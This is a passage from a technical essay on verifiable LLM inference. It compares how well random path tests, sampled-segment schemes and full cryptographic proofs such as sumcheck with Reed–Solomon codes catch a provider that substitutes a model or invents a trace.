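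Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can manipulate a language model's output in ways that make detection very unlikely, and they leave full soundness for language models as an open problem.

Strong other-model soundness may be easier to achieve, because the forger has to reproduce the substitute's output. Llama-2 computes 32,000 output scores from 4,096 hidden activations. If the substitute has its own output matrix, any choice of hidden activations will typically reproduce at most 4,096 of its scores under the advertised weights. At least 27,904 scores then fail an exact check. Each path starts at a random score, so it detects the forgery at least 87% of the time, whatever the forger does in earlier layers.

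However, this reasoning doesn't apply if the substitute has the same output matrix as the advertised model, as some fine-tuned copies do. It also assumes that the provider must account for all 32,000 scores. Most customers receive only text, and a provider that has to justify a single token can leave nearly all the scores unchanged.

### Other assessments from 2026

Allen and colleagues write in their survey that the path test provides strong guarantees under other-model soundness, and list full soundness as an open question. Anchuri co-wrote the survey, so this isn't an independent assessment. "Strong" also seems generous for a claim based on four pairs of models.

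Two other groups report similar limits in related schemes, though neither evaluated the path test itself. Lim and Yong prove randomly chosen segments of the trace and always prove the segments at both ends, which prevents a provider from changing the answer after making the proof. But the final segment will still pass if a provider invents activations in the middle and correctly computes the answer from them. In their run of Llama-2-70B, they proved 3 of the 161 middle segments, so the chance of catching a single false one was 1.9%.

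Lim and Yong cite Zamir's result as a limit on their own scheme too. Some of their checks on normalisation accept a range of values, and they haven't proved that every trace within this range produces the same tokens. They work for a company that plans to use the scheme, so they have little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

They also describe an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to private weights that require only trivial computation. All the equations hold, but the provider hasn't done the work it advertised. No check of a trace against committed weights can detect this, because the deception is in the weights.

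In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme in which the provider commits to its activations and the verifier challenges the layers that matter most for the output. The scheme adds less than 1% to the provider's running time. They state that the guarantee against accepting a wrong output is statistical and depends on how the verifier chooses its challenges. Only the commitment checks have a negligible error rate, and they don't establish where the committed numbers came from.

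## What would have to be proved for a security guarantee?

A security guarantee is a proved upper limit on the soundness error, the probability that a verifier accepts a wrong answer. Anchuri and colleagues prove such a limit for other-model soundness, which covers a provider that submits the real trace of a substitute model, but their theorem has two conditions. Nobody has proved that trained networks meet the first, and the random path test can't meet the second as they define it. Full cryptographic proofs need neither condition because their guarantees hold for any network and any trace, but these proofs take far more computation.

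### The conditional theorem

The theorem assumes the following:

- **Trace separation.** The probability that the two outputs are at least δ apart while the traces are less than τ apart is at most ε₁.
- **A good test.** The test always accepts the advertised model's real trace, and it accepts a trace at least τ away from that one with probability at most ε₂.

It concludes that

Pr[ outputs more than δ apart, and the test accepts ] ≤ ε₁ + ε₂

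A substitution succeeds when the outputs are more than δ apart and the test accepts the substitute's trace. If the traces are less than τ apart, trace separation has failed, which happens with probability at most ε₁. If they are at least τ apart, the test has accepted a distant trace, which happens with probability at most ε₂. These cases cover every successful substitution, so the probability of one is at most ε₁ + ε₂.

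Nothing in this argument is specific to neural networks. A second theorem shows that the verifier can read the weights and the trace through commitments instead of directly, with only a negligible increase in the error. The cryptographic part of the scheme therefore has a proof, and the open questions are about the networks and the test.

### Why one random path is not a "good test"

The definition of a good test covers every trace at least τ away from the honest one, including traces that no model would produce. Changing one activation in the last hidden layer of the honest trace, then computing the outputs from the changed layer, gives a bad case. A large enough change puts the trace any distance from the honest one, but only one local check fails. In a layer of 4,096 units, a random path misses that check with probability 4,095/4,096, so ε₂ is at least 99.97% and the theorem guarantees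 almost nothing.

The definition is also stronger than other-model soundness requires. A trace includes the outputs, so a wrong output moves the trace away from the honest one. In the toy network M, an output that is wrong by at least 1 makes the trace distance at least 0.25. A test that rejected every trace at least τ = 0.25 from the honest one would therefore reject every output wrong by 1 or more, however the provider made up the trace. Such a test would have full soundness without any assumption about trained networks.

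The theorem would hold if the definition covered only real traces of substitutes. Let ε₂ be the probability that the traces are at least τ apart and the test accepts the substitute's trace, over the same random draw of models and query as in trace separation. The proof works as before. The two versions compare as follows for the toy pair M and M′, with δ = 1 and x₂ uniformly distributed between 0 and 4.

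| τ | ε₁ | ε₂, every distant trace | Limit | ε₂, real traces only | Limit | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 41.7% | 41.7% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 15.7% | 50% | 65.7% | 33.3% | 49.0% | 41.2% |

After this repair, the trace distance is no longer essential. One could estimate the soundness error directly by running the test on many substitute traces and counting how often it accepts one whose output is off by more than δ. Splitting the error into two parts helps only if the parts are easier to prove separately.

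The split can also make a test look worse than it is. Every exact local check rejects M″, the copy of M with slightly raised weights. But if δ and τ are both 0.005, M″ counts as a failure of trace separation on the input (2, 1), because its outputs differ from M's by about 0.008 while its trace differs by only 0.0035.

### Estimating the two error rates

Without a proof, one can measure the two error rates for particular models. Anchuri and colleagues describe a procedure for this:

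1. Run the advertised model and a substitute on many queries. For each query, record the output distance and the trace distance, leaving out layers where the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' activations is 0.05 or less.
2. Treat each observed output distance as a possible δ. Among the queries with at least that output distance, set τ so that, for example, 99% of the trace distances are above it.
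3. For each pair of δ and τ, run the path test about 50 times on every query whose trace distance exceeds τ. The average acceptance rate is the estimate of ε₂.
4. Choose the smallest δ for which this estimate is low enough, for example at most 5%.
5. Repeat with five to ten substitutes, and use the smallest δ and the smallest τ found.

This procedure uses real traces of substitutes, so it measures the repaired version of ε₂, not the one in the formal definition. With the example targets of 1% and 5%, the error limit would be 6%, so about one wrong answer in 17 could still pass. The paper reports no such estimates, so its conclusion that the protocol has other-model soundness for the tested models is based only on the separation values.

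The last step is also flawed, because a smaller τ weakens the claim of trace separation, while a smaller δ strengthens it by covering more queries. Suppose one substitute meets the targets with δ = 1 and τ = 0.5, and another only with δ = 3 and τ = 0.2. The procedure would select δ = 1 and τ = 0.2, although the second substitute had not met the targets with δ = 1. Combining the largest δ with the smallest τ would be safer, but the path test would then have to run again, because a smaller τ adds traces that the earlier runs left out.

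### The missing theorems

A theorem on trace separation would have to specify a class of models, such as all those that one training recipe can produce from a family of datasets. It would then have to show that if two models in the class give different outputs, their traces differ by a sizeable amount on nearly all queries. The theorem can't cover all networks, because the network with an idle unit and its altered copy are a counterexample, so it would also have to show that ordinary training rarely produces such pairs. The identifiability theorems discussed earlier aren't enough, since they give no minimum distance between traces.

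Anchuri and colleagues write that machine-learning researchers widely accept trace separation, but that a security proof needs stronger theoretical guarantees. They suggest that no theorem exists because the result is hard to prove. However, the survey remark they cite is weaker than trace separation, so researchers may not agree on the property that the proof needs.

**The number of failed checks.** Even a proof of trace separation would leave a gap, because distant traces can pass most local checks. If a fraction fᵢ of the units in layer i fail their checks, and each layer is fully connected to the next, a random path finds a failure with probability

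1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_L)

With 32 layers and 1% failing in each, this is 27.5%. Proving a lower bound on the fractions fᵢ would establish other-model soundness without using trace distance.

It might also be easier to prove, because it concerns one layer at a time. Suppose a unit has no non-linear function, and changes in its weights create a gap between its claimed and recomputed values. If this gap is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, a check with tolerance t passes with probability at most 0.8t/s. A proof would have to show that s is large compared with t for most units. For that, training must change most units' weights enough, and the activations must vary in the directions in which the weights changed.

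*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives the closest measurement so far. Its blocks are pieces of the computation, such as a matrix multiplication. When all the matrix multiplications were quantised, blocks accounting for 68% of the computation fell outside their rounding tolerance. This suggests that a quantised substitute fails many local checks, but the figure doesn't give the fractions fᵢ because a block contains many units.

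By definition, a good test accepts every honest trace. An exact check can't guarantee this when providers use different hardware, because honest traces can differ slightly. A practical theorem would have to limit both false alarms and soundness error. Zamir's result, described earlier, rules this out for some networks when the provider can invent the trace. Restricting the provider to real traces helps only if it can't design the substitute network, because it could choose weights that produce the harmful small errors.

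Measurements alone are unlikely to show that false alarms are rare enough. Song aims for at most one failed proof per million honest responses, and found no false rejections among 3.8 million honest blocks and rows. By the sample-size formula used earlier, the true rate could still be as high as 0.8 per million, so a proof with 315 samples could fail about once in 4,000 responses. Reaching the target requires assuming that rounding errors in the provider's software stay within known limits.

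**Arbitrary traces.** Because of the 1/N limit, it is impossible to prove that the path test has a low error rate against invented traces. Full soundness requires a test that can detect a trace with only one wrong unit.

### How one error can affect every check

The simplest such test is Freivalds' algorithm, which combines all the sums in a layer using random multipliers. If the arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a prime p and a sum is wrong, only one value of that sum's multiplier can hide the error once the other multipliers are fixed. The verifier therefore misses the error with probability 1/p, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime.

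This works less well in floating-point arithmetic because the total includes every unit's rounding error. With multipliers of +1 or −1, the rounding errors from 4,096 units, if independent, add up to about 64 times a typical one, which could hide a small error in one unit. The verifier also needs the weights. Lim and Yong note that a commitment to secret weights is not enough, and they use Freivalds checks only as a separate diagnostic.

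Cryptographic proofs extend this idea to the whole trace with a method called a zerocheck. Write down, for every unit, the claimed activation minus the recomputed one. For M′ on the input (2, 1), this gives (1, 0, 0, 0) under M's weights. The verifier picks random numbers z₁ and z₂ and multiplies the four differences by

(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂), z₁(1 − z₂), (1 − z₁)z₂ and z₁z₂

The total is (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂), which is zero only if z₁ or z₂ equals 1. With arithmetic modulo 101, the verifier therefore misses the error for 2% of the choices of z₁ and z₂, whereas it would miss the same error half the time by following a random path. For 2ⁿ differences, the verifier needs n random numbers and misses an error with probability at most n divided by the number of values each random number can take. For a trace of 50 million activations, it needs 26 random numbers.

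The verifier can't add up 50 million terms itself, so the provider proves the total with the sumcheck protocol. In each of n rounds, the provider sends a short polynomial and the verifier replies with a random number. At the end, the verifier needs only one weighted sum of the committed values, with weights that depend on the random numbers. The provider supplies this sum, and an error-correcting code lets the verifier check it against the commitment.

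A Reed–Solomon code treats a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and stores the polynomial's values at more points than there are coefficients. For example, the trace (3, 3, 6, 0) becomes 3 + 3x + 6x². Changing the first entry to 4 raises the polynomial's value by 1 at every point. Two different polynomials with four coefficients can agree at no more than three points, so if the provider stores eight values, the encodings of any two different traces differ in at least five places, even if the traces themselves differ in only one of their four entries.

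The verifier doesn't know the correct encoded trace. But to justify a false sum, the provider would have to combine parts of different encoded lists, which disagree in more than half their positions. A modest number of random openings would therefore very likely expose the inconsistency.

Solberg's system, Sable, uses both techniques. Encoding doubles the length of its lists, and the verifier opens them at 153 random places. Each opening has at most about a 0.72 chance of missing an inconsistency, so the chance that all 153 miss it is at most about 2⁻⁷³. The provider must also solve a puzzle that takes about 2³⁰ hash computations per attempt, which lowers the error per hash computation to about 2⁻¹⁰³. A provider that computed 2⁶⁴ hashes would have about a one in 700 billion chance of cheating successfully.

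This guarantee is full soundness, since it covers any output and any invented trace. It rests on the following assumptions:

- The hash function behaves like a random function.
- The committed weights are within the permitted range. For open models, anyone can check this by recomputing the commitment.
- The analysis of the code is correct. Solberg combines known theorems in a way that no published theorem covers exactly, although this part has a wide safety margin.

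The theorem applies to the integer version of the model, so the provider has to serve that version. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has 8.3% higher perplexity than the original and scores 81.8% instead of 83.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The proofs also reveal parts of the encoded weights. After about 19,000 proofs, a customer could reconstruct the whole model, so the system suits only models with public weights. FlashProve avoids this problem, and Solberg reports that its developers proved the protocol sound in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

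### Sampling without an error-correcting code

A provider can save work by proving only part of the computation. In Lim and Yong's scheme, the provider proves the two end segments of a run and a random sample of the M segments between them. If b of these M segments are wrong and the verifier samples s of them, the probability of missing all the wrong ones is

C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For Llama-2-70B, M was 161 and s was 3, so the chance of finding one wrong segment is 3/161, the 1.9% mentioned earlier. Sampling 20 segments would raise this to 12.4%, or to 66% if eight segments were wrong.

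If each audit has a 3/161 chance of detection, 37 independent audits give a 50% chance and 160 give 95%. Each proof of the 70-billion-weight model took 1,259 seconds on a processor with 2 terabytes of memory, so 160 audits would take 56 hours. To reach 95% in one audit, the provider would have to prove 153 of the 161 segments. Sable's verifier also opens 153 places, but in encoded lists of up to 16.8 million numbers.

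Their formula assumes that the commitments are binding, that the proof of each segment is sound, and that the provider can't predict or influence the sample. It assumes nothing about how neural networks behave. Proving a whole segment also catches a single wrong unit inside it, so the chance of detecting that unit is 3/161, about 76 times the 1/4,096 limit for one random path.

Baser and colleagues sample within layers as well. Suppose the verifier selects layer ℓ with probability p, a fraction ρ of that layer's checkable values have errors above the tolerance, and the verifier checks k of them at random. Then

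Pr[ the verifier accepts ] ≤ 1 − p · [ 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ ]

plus a negligible term for breaking the commitments. If a verifier always checked the same important layers, p would be zero elsewhere and a provider could safely cheat there. They therefore choose a random set of layers some of the time. If p is 10%, k is 100 and one value in 4,096 is wrong, the chance of detection is 0.24%.

The fraction ρ, like fᵢ in the path test, is unknown, so the bound is useful only to someone who knows what fraction of the checks a wrong trace fails. If every error stays below the tolerance, ρ is zero and the verifier may always accept. In experiments, the scheme detected about 96% of the attacks on Llama-2-13B, but that figure applies only to those attacks and doesn't follow from the bound.

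Song's scheme works with ordinary floating-point models and hides the weights. The provider commits to its weights and to a rounding tolerance for each operation. After each response, it commits to the trace, and a hash of the commitments selects random blocks, with expensive blocks more likely to be chosen. A cryptographic proof then shows that each selected block's output is close enough to the value recomputed from its recorded inputs. If blocks accounting for a share σ of the computing cost are wrong, k samples all miss them with probability

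(1 − σ)ᵏ

By default, σ is 1/2 and the verifier takes 105 samples from each of three pools. The verifier then misses with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵ on one attempt, or at most 2⁻⁴¹ if the provider retries 2⁶⁴ times. Lowering σ to 0.1 raises the total from 315 to 2,073 samples and multiplies the proving time by about 6.6.

The guarantee applies only when the wrong share reaches the threshold. At the default setting, it does not cover a provider that replaces almost half the tokens in every response. Song also describes an attack on an 80-layer model in which the provider records zeros above layer 6 for the earlier part of the text. By Song's estimate, this skips 92% of the computation on that part, but only about 4% of the computation counts as wrong, because the later blocks correctly process the zeros they receive. Song excludes this attack as too exotic, but it shows that a trace can be very far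 from the one an honest provider would record and still pass nearly all its local checks.

The table compares how well each method detects one wrong hidden unit. The proving times come from different models and machines, so they indicate only rough orders of magnitude.

| Method | Chance of catching one wrong unit | Proving time | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random path (Anchuri and colleagues) | at most 0.024% | 0.006 s | Llama-2-7B |
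| Sampled values (Baser and colleagues) | 0.24% in the example above | 0.1 s | Llama-2-13B |
| Sampled segments (Lim and Yong) | 1.9% | 1,259 s | Llama-2-70B |
| Sampled blocks (Song) | no guarantee | 450 s | Qwen3-0.6B |
| Full proof (Solberg) | practically 100% | 92.5 s | Qwen2.5-32B |

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes another compromise, which is to verify the model's answer with the same methods that hide the customer's data from the provider. One of its protocols was about 15 times as fast as a leading full proof on Llama-2-7B, but it gives weaker guarantees.

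### Would cheap full proofs make trace separation unnecessary?

Full proofs, which don't depend on trace separation, may already be practical for many purposes because the provider doesn't have to prove every answer. At Sable's speed, proving one randomly chosen answer in 1,000 would add only 4 to 5% to the computing time. If a provider cheated on 10% of its answers, 29 such audits would have a 95% chance of catching it. A customer who needs certainty about one answer could also pay for a proof, which Solberg prices at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens.

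Even if a full proof took no longer than running the model, proving every answer would double the provider's computation, so the path test would still need much less computation for routine checks. Faster proofs could also improve the path test. Anchuri and colleagues suggest that the provider could prove that the selected path passes without revealing its activations or weights. This would address the objection that the test exposes parts of a secret model, but it wouldn't raise the chance of choosing a path that contains an error.

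Trace separation also remains relevant for providers that don't want to switch to an integer version of their model. Song's scheme avoids the switch, but its guarantee concerns the share of computation that is wrong. Song measures each model to find out whether a cheaper model or a quantised copy produces enough wrong computation. This is similar to testing for trace separation, but it counts failed local checks instead of measuring how far apart the traces are.
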